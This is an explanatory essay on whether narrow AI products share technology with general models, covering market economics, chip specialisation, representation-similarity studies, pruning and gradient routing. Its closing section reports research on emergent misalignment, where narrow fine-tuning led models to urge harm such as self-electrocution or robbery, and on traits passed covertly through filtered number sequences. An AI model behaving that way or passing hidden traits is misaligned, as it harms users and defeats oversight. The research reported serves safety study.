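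When there are many possible fields, specialists fall into three groups. Contributors improve the core before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. Two questions usually determine a firm's group. The first is whether its share of the revenue from the unimproved core would exceed its cost of entering the market. The second is whether the first small improvement would earn the firm more than it costs. A firm contributes if both answers are yes, free-rides if only the first is yes, and abstains if both are no. If only the second is yes, the firm has to work out whether a larger improvement would make the venture profitable.

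Prompting an assistant, as the furniture shop does, is close to free-riding, while fine-tuning one is a contribution. Both assistants use the same core technology, so a large amount of specialised work in a product is not evidence that its underlying technology is separate.

Several assumptions limit how well the model describes the current market. It assumes that customers hand over a share of revenue, but they commonly pay by the token, as the posted prices in Zhu's data show. The basic version also assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, but a shop that could fall back on its own small network or its old rules could demand better terms. In the version with squared costs, the specialist's improvement does not depend on how good the core already is, whereas real customers may well do less fine-tuning as the models they rent improve.

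### Leaving a general technology for a specialised one

Computer hardware has involved a similar choice. For decades most software ran on central processing units (CPUs), which can carry out any kind of calculation. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe the cycle that sustained CPUs, in which sales paid for better chips and better chips attracted more buyers. A specialised chip could be much faster at one job, but designing and manufacturing one with the latest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, and far fewer customers shared that cost.

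Thompson and Spanuth compare spending the same total amount on a specialised chip that is faster from the start or on a series of universal chips that keep improving. If the universal chips improve quickly, they soon catch up, and the specialised chip is worth buying only in very large numbers. At their peak rate of improvement, 48% a year, CPUs would become about 50 times better in a decade. At the 8% a year of 2008 to 2013, they would only double in the same time.

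| Speed-up from the specialised chip | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown made specialisation worthwhile for far smaller markets. It also weakened the cycle, since each group that left universal chips took away some of the money for improving CPUs. Applications with small markets, or with calculations that gain little from special hardware, stayed on those chips, which improved more slowly. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports that Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting software for specialised chips at $11 a line, an expense that discourages firms that left from returning.

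Whether companies build specialist models depends on how fast general models improve as well as on their price. A company that expects next year's general model to beat the specialist it could build today has good reason to wait. If general models stopped improving, specialists would keep their lead for longer, and more companies would find them worth building. Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, which would fit the beginning of such a change, but seven months is too short to show one.

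The analogy fails in an important respect, because a firm can fine-tune a general model into a specialist at modest cost but can't turn a CPU into a specialised chip by showing it examples. Customers can therefore specialise while still using and paying for the general technology. The hardware example also shows that specialisation at one layer can support generality at another, since general-purpose AI was developed on specialised processors. Graphics chips run fewer kinds of program than CPUs do, but they made deep learning much faster. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that the speed-up on one network was more than 35-fold.

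### The worry about a single general architecture

Goertzel fears nearly the reverse of what Voss described. He told Fast Company that the industry is "betting everything on copying GPT", which he considers wasteful because the models all do about the same thing. He said that when something works, everyone wants to commit even more heavily to it. The article's reporter adds that with so much money at stake, laboratories have little room to invest seriously in other approaches.

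In the cost model, such a lock-in could arise because a developer that has already paid F for one architecture can improve it and rent it out immediately. A different architecture would require a new F before it earned anything, and it would have to overtake a rival that used its customers' payments to improve every year. CPUs benefited from the same kind of cycle for decades.

Goertzel has an interest in the matter because he leads SingularityNET and the OpenCog Foundation (Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*), which back a rival architecture. He still guesses that transformers may make up 20% of an eventual AGI, though he calls language models narrow systems that look very general (Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*). François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, has complained more sharply that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.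 Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

Voss and Goertzel agree that commercial success diverts effort from AGI, but their arguments have opposite implications for shared technology. If the pressure Voss describes dominates, each firm accumulates its own hand-built solutions, and products have less and less in common. Almost every product uses the same learning algorithm and architecture, and often the same weights, if Goertzel's dominates. The two pressures can also operate together at different layers. For example, a company in a hurry may rent a standard model and write its refund rules by hand.

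The lock-in is incomplete so far. Goertzel himself names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence as places where researchers are exploring other neural architectures that might keep learning. *Transformer* describes researchers who have left frontier companies, with billions of dollars in funding, to pursue alternatives such as systems that learn purely by reinforcement. The dominant architecture is also changing. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites commercial models such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next that combine attention with state space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text. Dubach also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that somebody will find a new architecture that is as big an advance as the transformer was.

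If somebody develops a replacement for the transformer, the developers who train new models will pay most of the cost of switching. A company that rents its core model could switch for little more than the cost of adapting and retesting its product, so narrow products could continue to share a core after the transformer is replaced.

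## Experiments on whether separately trained networks learn the same representations

The furniture shop's small ticket network and a general chatbot have no weights in common, but both must distinguish a complaint about a late sofa from one about a broken lamp. If separately trained networks build similar representations to do this, narrow and general-purpose AI share more than a training method. Researchers test for this similarity by feeding both networks the same inputs and comparing the resulting activity. They don't compare the weights directly because two networks can do the same job with their nodes in a different order.

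### How to compare two networks

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The distance between two inputs' embeddings indicates how similarly the network represents them. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two networks by listing each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and counting how many appear on both lists.

In the invented example below, each network encodes a message as a single number, though real networks use hundreds or thousands. The neighbour columns list the two messages closest to each one.

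| Message | Ticket network | Neighbours | General model | Neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Where is my sofa? | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, E | 1/2 |
| B. My bed is three weeks late | 1 | A, C | 2 | A, E | 1/2 |
| C. The table has three legs | 5 | D, E | 7 | D, E | 2/2 |
| D. The lamp arrived smashed | 6 | C, E | 10 | C, E | 2/2 |
| E. I want my money back | 8 | C, D | 3 | A, B | 0/2 |

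The average overlap is 0.6, but two unrelated networks would average 0.5, because each list picks two of only four other messages. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level for lists of k neighbours drawn from n inputs is k/(n − 1). With only the nearest neighbour, the overlap in this example is still 0.6 but chance falls to 0.25, so a score means little without k and n.

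Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, including distant ones. Let K_ij be the similarity of inputs i and j in one network and L_ij their similarity in the other, both measured after subtracting each network's average embedding. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The score is 1 when the two sets of similarities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With one number per message, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is 0.36 here. Without the refund request it would be 0.98, so the choice of test inputs can determine the result.

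Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. An engineer cuts both networks in the middle and joins the early layers of one to the late layers of the other with a small trained connecting layer. If the hybrid still performs well, the representations at the cut are compatible, at least after that conversion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes how Lenc and Vedaldi used the method in 2015 to join a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places. The hybrid still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues had copied layers from one image network into another and found that early layers also transfer better between tasks. These older results showed that networks trained for different narrow tasks can share their first steps,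 such as detecting edges.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make the much broader claim that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will recover the same structure.

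"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by measuring how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped from one model to another, using 1,000 photographs of places. It also tested each model on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, while weak models varied more. This is only indirect evidence about narrow AI, because many of the models had learned from synthetic images and one was untrained. A model could therefore be weak because of unusual training data rather than a narrow purpose.

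To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They measured the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models and recorded the result for the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. That is still well above chance, which for a single pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

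They propose three causes of convergence:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all of them.
- A network with more capacity is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

These causes apply much less to a small network with one job. A ticket sorter with three categories has few constraints, and its simplest solution may be a shortcut, such as treating every message that contains "weeks" as a late delivery. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge, because their argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks.

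### What remains after correcting for size and chance

Gröger and colleagues found that a network's size can inflate similarity scores. Greater width, meaning more values in each embedding, raises the CKA similarity score of unrelated embeddings roughly in proportion to the ratio of values to test inputs. Greater depth inflates scores because researchers often report the best-matching pair of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above the average.

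To correct for both, they shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

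When Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely in which inputs they place near each other, but there is little evidence that they also match more closely in the distances between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which uses similar calibration, also argues for shared structure over shared geometry.

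Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be a poodle because there is no other beagle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 inputs to millions. The overlap between vision and language models fell when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stayed small, but was stable when k grew to 1% of the collection. The models shared broad groupings more than fine distinctions. The overlap between models that worked with the same kind of data stayed stable even at small k, which is encouraging for comparisons between a narrow text product and a general language model.

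In another experiment, *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) replaced every caption with a similar one from another picture. Human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong, yet most of the measured similarity remained. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence that two systems would both detect a small but important shadow on an X-ray.

### Translating between embedding spaces

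Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Search engines and similar software use embedding models, which represent texts as vectors and give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Two such models usually have incompatible coordinates. Translating between them is fairly easy with a set of texts that both models have encoded, but Jha and colleagues did it without one. The task resembles aligning two unlabelled maps of the same country by the shapes of their coastlines.

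Their system, vec2vec, has an input adapter for each model, a shared network in the middle, and an output adapter for each model. Training imposes several conditions at once:

- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return it to where it started.
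- Texts that are close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

When Jha and colleagues removed the distance or round-trip condition, accuracy fell to zero.

The researchers trained each translator on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. For each new text, they then checked whether its translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. It was 82% to 100% of the time across all 20 pairings of five text models. Some pairings were easy because three of the models came from the same base model and their embeddings nearly matched before translation. The results were more impressive for models with different bases, such as IBM's Granite and GTR, where translating from the first to the second raised accuracy from zero to 99%. The translations also preserved some of the texts'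 content. For certain pairs of models, existing software could recover information from the translated embeddings of as many as 80% of 50 company emails.

These results are strong evidence that text models share a common geometry, though the method is probably less reliable than they suggest. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Performance was much worse on hospital records. Between models with different bases, translation found the correct record only 1% to 60% of the time, still far above the chance rate of about 0.01%. The translators had not trained on medical text, and the records may have resembled one another more than ordinary passages do. Results were also weak for CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, with translation into its space correct at most 35% of the time.

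All of these models were built for general use. Their shared geometry makes it plausible that one company's model could replace another's inside a product, but a network trained only on furniture complaints might have a quite different one.

### Narrow networks compared with broad ones

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the number of tasks on which networks were trained. The networks learned about 5,075 real cities from code numbers for the cities and answers to geometric questions, without ever seeing the coordinates. Networks trained on a single task laid out the cities very differently depending on the task. Those trained on distances arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on angles spread them over a surface.

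Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations than single-task networks, with a CKA of about 0.85 in most of the layers compared, even when they had no task in common. The single-task networks were about as accurate on their own tasks, so lower skill does not explain their differences. Networks could not learn one task, deciding whether two lines cross, on its own, but could learn it alongside any other. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

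This supports the first of Huh's proposed causes and is the cleanest evidence that narrow training leads to idiosyncratic representations. But it comes from a small artificial world, and Park compared networks only with others of the same breadth. A high score between broad networks does not measure how far a narrow network's representations are from theirs.

Park also fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in all its other tasks when it learned about them through questions about angles, but only for distances when it learned about them through distances. Similarly, a fine-tuned shop assistant might learn to sort complaints about a new range of wardrobes but be unable to answer other questions about them, even though its original core handled both jobs.

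*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others took strings of letters that encode molecules or proteins. The main measure of similarity combined CKA with nearest neighbours. Models that were better at predicting the energy of materials aligned more closely with the best-performing model.

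The comparison included three general language models: a version of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. Their representations of molecules written as strings aligned strongly with those of specialised chemistry models that take the same strings as input. They also aligned with the representations of the atom-based models about as well as those chemistry models' representations did. This is direct evidence that specialised and general models can organise the same inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the language models predict chemical properties as well as the specialised models do.

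One exception was MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, which predicted their energies well but aligned only weakly with the other high-performing models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it found a good solution for its own field that doesn't carry over to others. A broader model called Orb V3 substantially outperforms it on a more varied set of molecules, which supports this reading. But many of the models in the comparison had been trained on materials and were unfamiliar with small molecules, so they may have agreed with one another partly because they all missed the same details. The measure used in this comparison also uses all distances at once, and Gröger and colleagues found that such measures are sensitive to width. However, MACE-OFF also differed from nearly all the atom-based models trained on materials when Edamadaka and colleagues used their neighbour-based measure.

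Most models in the study performed poorly on large, complex molecules, which were unfamiliar to them, yet they learned nearly the same information. The models grouped by architecture on these molecules and by training data on familiar materials. High similarity between two models can therefore mean that they have found the same good representation or that they share a blind spot, and only their performance on the task shows which.

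Specialising a broad model can also make its representations less similar to those of other broad models. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, but that fine-tuning it on image categories reduced this alignment. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports a related effect. Both findings fit Dalla Riva's theorem, since a model that needs only to predict labels can represent two inputs the same way even if their captions would differ.

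### Similar representations without the same computation

If two networks agree about which inputs are alike, they may still do different things with them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, demonstrate this mathematically for networks with two layers and no curved functions between them, and with simulations of more realistic networks. A simple case shows why. Suppose the hidden layer produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output is their sum. Multiplying h₁ by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every output unchanged:

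(1/100) · (100h₁) + h₂ = h₁ + h₂

Distances in the hidden layer now depend almost entirely on h₁, so many inputs get new nearest neighbours. Conversely, a network that keeps the original h₁ and h₂ but outputs h₁ − h₂ has the same representation but computes a different function.

Braun and colleagues found that this freedom shrinks when a network must tolerate small errors in its weights. Such a network has to use a representation suited to its task. Trained networks may therefore be similar both because they perform the same function and because they must tolerate such errors.

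Stitching seems to test function more directly, but it can also mislead. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. Layers so far apart should not have fitted if the connecting layer had only converted one representation into its equivalent. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the connecting layer finds some other representation that happens to give similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses successful stitches between networks trained to rely on different visual cues. One network might recognise a cow by its shape and the other by its hide, so they would fail on different pictures.

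*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that similarity measures based on correlations cannot establish what a representation is about. If every customer who wants money back writes "refund", a network may encode the wish or just the word, and the measured similarities would be the same in either case. Testing the network on new inputs that express the wish without the word, such as "I'd rather have the cash", can settle the practical part of the question.

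In language models, the gap between representation and behaviour seems large. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that they represented inputs similarly but reasoned differently. The CKA between untrained models was 0.864, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the common transformer architecture, though the models' width may also inflate the score. Either way, a high raw CKA between a narrow product and a general model would be poor evidence that they had learned the same things.

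## Experiments on making a narrow system without a general one

The furniture shop may not care whether its ticket network works like a chatbot internally, as long as an engineer can build it without starting from a general model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building strong narrow systems. A network trained only on its own task may fail to learn it, and the parts of a general network that perform a narrow task may be hard to separate from the rest.

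### A skill that narrow training did not teach

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. In a task designed by Michaud and colleagues, the network receives a few switches followed by a row of data bits. Each switch stands for a fixed, non-overlapping set of positions in the row. The correct answer is the parity of all the data bits whose switches are on. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

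In a small case with two switches and the data bits 1011, switch A covers positions 1 and 3, and switch B covers positions 2 and 4.

| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The answer in the last row is also the parity of the two answers above it, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do A and B only needs to combine those two values.

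The main experiment used four switches, each covering four of 64 data bits. With all four switches on, the network must compute the parity of 16 bits. This composite task is hard to learn directly because finding only some of the bits doesn't improve accuracy. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 is still right only half the time, since the missing bit is equally likely to be one or zero. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and almost none are available until the network has found the whole set, which is one of about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions, and once the network has learned the four-bit parities, the composite task is just the parity of four values.

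The difficulty comes from the learning method. Someone who knew in advance that the answer was a parity could engineer a solution by hand far more easily, by treating about 70 examples as linear equations and solving for the 16 positions.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically in fewer than 200 million. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion samples. Extra practice can't explain the difference, because only a fifth of the mixed samples were composite. A typical successful network had seen at most 40 million composite samples, 2% of what the networks trained on that task alone saw.

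These networks had two hidden layers, the rows of nodes between input and output. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help. Still, 19 is far more than none, so the simple tasks must also help in some way that does not need a second layer.

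Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know how common such strong effects are in real work. They note that many narrow models learn well from their own field's data, and that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. Partial knowledge also helps in ticket sorting, unlike in parity. A network that has learned only that "late" suggests a delivery complaint already does better than chance. The broader training that helped here consisted of four closely related exercises, and was much narrower than a general-purpose model's training. The experiment shows that training on more than the target task can be necessary in practice. Park's network, which learned to judge crossing lines only alongside another task, also supports this conclusion. Neither experiment shows how many commercial tasks have this structure.

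### Cutting a narrow network out of a general one

If a general network already exists, a developer can try to prune it down to one skill. Michaud and colleagues scored each component by how much its removal changes the average error on the wanted task:

score = | average error without the component − average error with it |

They then removed the components with the lowest scores. This would work perfectly if every skill had nodes of its own.

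The researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then pruned them to keep only one. Even after they had pruned as much as they could while preserving performance on that family, a little retraining often restored some of the performance on the other. How entangled the two families were varied between training runs. The researchers then trained the networks further on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the weights. The penalty takes the square root of the sum of each node's squared weights and adds these up over all nodes, which tends to shrink all of a node's weights to zero together. This let the researchers prune more aggressively, and they could no longer recover performance on the unwanted family.

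They next compared pruning with the alternatives on handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 nodes each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise even digits with at least 97% accuracy, using as few nodes and training examples as possible. Pruning the general network beat both distilling it into a small network and training a small network from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden nodes, only pruning reached 97% consistently.

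The last test used Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, and the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned the model, then trained it on Python files to recover lost performance. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned model did substantially better than transformers trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. They call this result tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings to each model's size.

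Removing components at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores. Targeted pruning did less damage at first, but the difference disappeared after recovery training. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the targeted version had returned to the original model's error of about 1.3, the random version's error was 1.301.

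If a separate group of neurons held the model's knowledge of Python, random pruning should have destroyed much of that group and left a lasting disadvantage. The result suggests that the skill is spread over many components, or that recovery training quickly rebuilds it from what remains. It does not settle whether a general model consists of many circuits or one procedure, since a single circuit can also be spread over many neurons.

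The comparison is also weaker for channels than for neurons. Measuring the true effect of every removal in a language model takes too long, so the researchers estimated the scores from gradients. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels, so targeted pruning of channels was close to random pruning. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python. These models may have become narrow, or they may be smaller general models that were trained most recently on Python.

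### Counting the cost of the general parent

Pruning seems to take little compute partly because someone else has already trained the parent model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, included the parent's training in their comparison. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, removed half of what the pruning method could remove, and retrained the remainder on another 50 billion tokens. They compared it with networks of the same final design, trained from random weights on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

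| What the pruning removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With equal retraining, starting from the parent was a clear advantage. When the new network also trained on the parent's share of the data, it overtook the models that had lost whole layers or channels, although models pruned by two other coarse methods remained slightly more accurate. This comparison slightly favors the parent, because training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the network in the first row needed about three-fifths of the computation that went into the pruned network.

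Removing individual weights preserved more of what the parent had learned, but on most hardware it makes the network little or no faster. The advantage of starting from a parent also shrank as more of the network was removed, and it had nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed about 81% of the weights. A developer who wants a very small network may therefore gain little from starting with a large general one.

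All these models trained on general text, so the experiment is about making small models, not narrow ones. The 50-billion-token column is the relevant comparison for a company that can download the parent for free, and pruning does better there. The 250-billion-token column better shows whether good small models need a general parent, and apparently they often don't.

### Adding one field's data from the start

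Another possibility is to include data from the intended field when pre-training a smaller model. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, did this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from one field (written music, chemistry or mathematical proofs). It then fine-tuned each model on data from the same field and compared it with models that were given this data only during fine-tuning.

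Seeing material from the field before fine-tuning lowered the model's error on new material from that field by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but so are those from making the model larger. On proofs, the model with 1 billion weights beat one with 3 billion that had seen no proofs before fine-tuning. The smaller model closed 81% of the gap to the larger one on music and 23% on chemistry.

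The explanation supports broad training. Each field's collection held only about 300 million tokens. When a model trained on this data without general text mixed in, its error on new material from the field began to rise after roughly five passes, a sign that it was memorising the examples. With general text mixed in, the model could repeat the same data about 33 times with less harm. At least 95% of the pre-training data was still general, so even the specialised models were broadly trained. DatologyAI did not train a model from scratch on one field alone, and such a model would probably have done badly with so little data.

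The company has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of data matters. It estimates that pre-training the small model costs more than fine-tuning a large one, and that lower running costs make up the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use. At 500 tokens a call, even a telephone company with a million calls a day would take five and a half years to use that many.

### Giving a skill its own place in the network

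Michaud and colleagues found that skills were spread through networks trained in the ordinary way. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a training method that can confine a skill to chosen parts of a network by limiting which weights each kind of example can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network made predictions, but training changed only the reserved weights. On some articles about other subjects, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to make predictions without them. They used ordinary training for the remaining articles. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed much of the model's knowledge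 of biology and left most of its other knowledge in place.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the model on biology until it performed as well on the subject as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens. A model that had been trained normally and then put through unlearning needed only 13 million, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Keeping biology separate slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%.

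The method also worked when some of the data was unlabeled. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the training data included 144 million unlabeled tokens of Spanish. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error instead of performance on practical tasks.

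It seems harder to impose this order on a model after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses models divided into subnetworks called experts, and tries to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. After the deletion, the rest of the model still held knowledge worth 30.5 to 36.6 points on a biology test, which a further clean-up step had to remove.

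So the spread of skills partly results from how developers train models. But removing one skill from a general model is much easier than keeping one skill and discarding everything else. The biology weights in Shilov's model were trained to work with the rest of the network, so they would probably be of little use alone. A refund assistant made by isolating one skill would still need whatever part of the network processes English.

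### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Developers of specialised models usually fine-tune a general model instead, as Michaud and colleagues observe. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can affect a model's behaviour far beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, answered with code that had security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists support for eradicating humanity and advice to users to electrocute themselves. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

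In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions designed to bring out bad intentions. Wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also report that Turner's team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

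To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into about 2 million recurring patterns. One that grew stronger after the bad training normally appears when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing during pre-training. In their view, strengthening a nasty one is an easy way to make bad code or bad advice more likely, but it also brings out that character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar patterns in four models with published weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used a model's internal activity before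 narrow fine-tuning to partly predict its score afterward. Both results suggest that narrow fine-tuning draws on what the general model had already learned.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the field of the fine-tuning. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for deterioration:

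shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it stayed near zero when the models trained on good answers to the same questions. Size did not predict how susceptible a model was.

The results at both extremes may have other explanations. Ministral's scores on ability tests fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. Each combination also had only one training run. The results also depend on how the models are questioned. On the eight questions from Betley's original test, these models gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00 after training on insecure code, though the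 wider test detected more discriminatory answers.

The fine-tuning method may determine the outcome in some cases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion weights. Training a small add-on to the weights on insecure code activated the misaligned character, but training all the weights on the same data did not.

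An ordinary company would not deliberately train its assistant on bad answers, but it might do so by accident. In Wang's experiments, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when three-quarters were. The furniture shop's archive is probably less dangerous than these datasets because people wrote it. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. A shop that asks another AI model to write its training examples may need to check them more carefully.

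The damage was easy to reverse. Retraining Wang's insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model good conduct from nothing, and it must therefore have kept most of what it had learned before. But after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general conduct had recovered further than its behaviour on the narrow task.

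A product tuned for one job may therefore still be a general system internally, and the tuning may change that system in ways that tests of the job do not reveal. The shop could check a thousand replies about wardrobes and miss a change in how its assistant answers a customer who mentions being desperate for money.

Distilling the assistant into a smaller network might not remove such a change. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training a student model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

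## Tests of specialists against generalists in code, medicine and science

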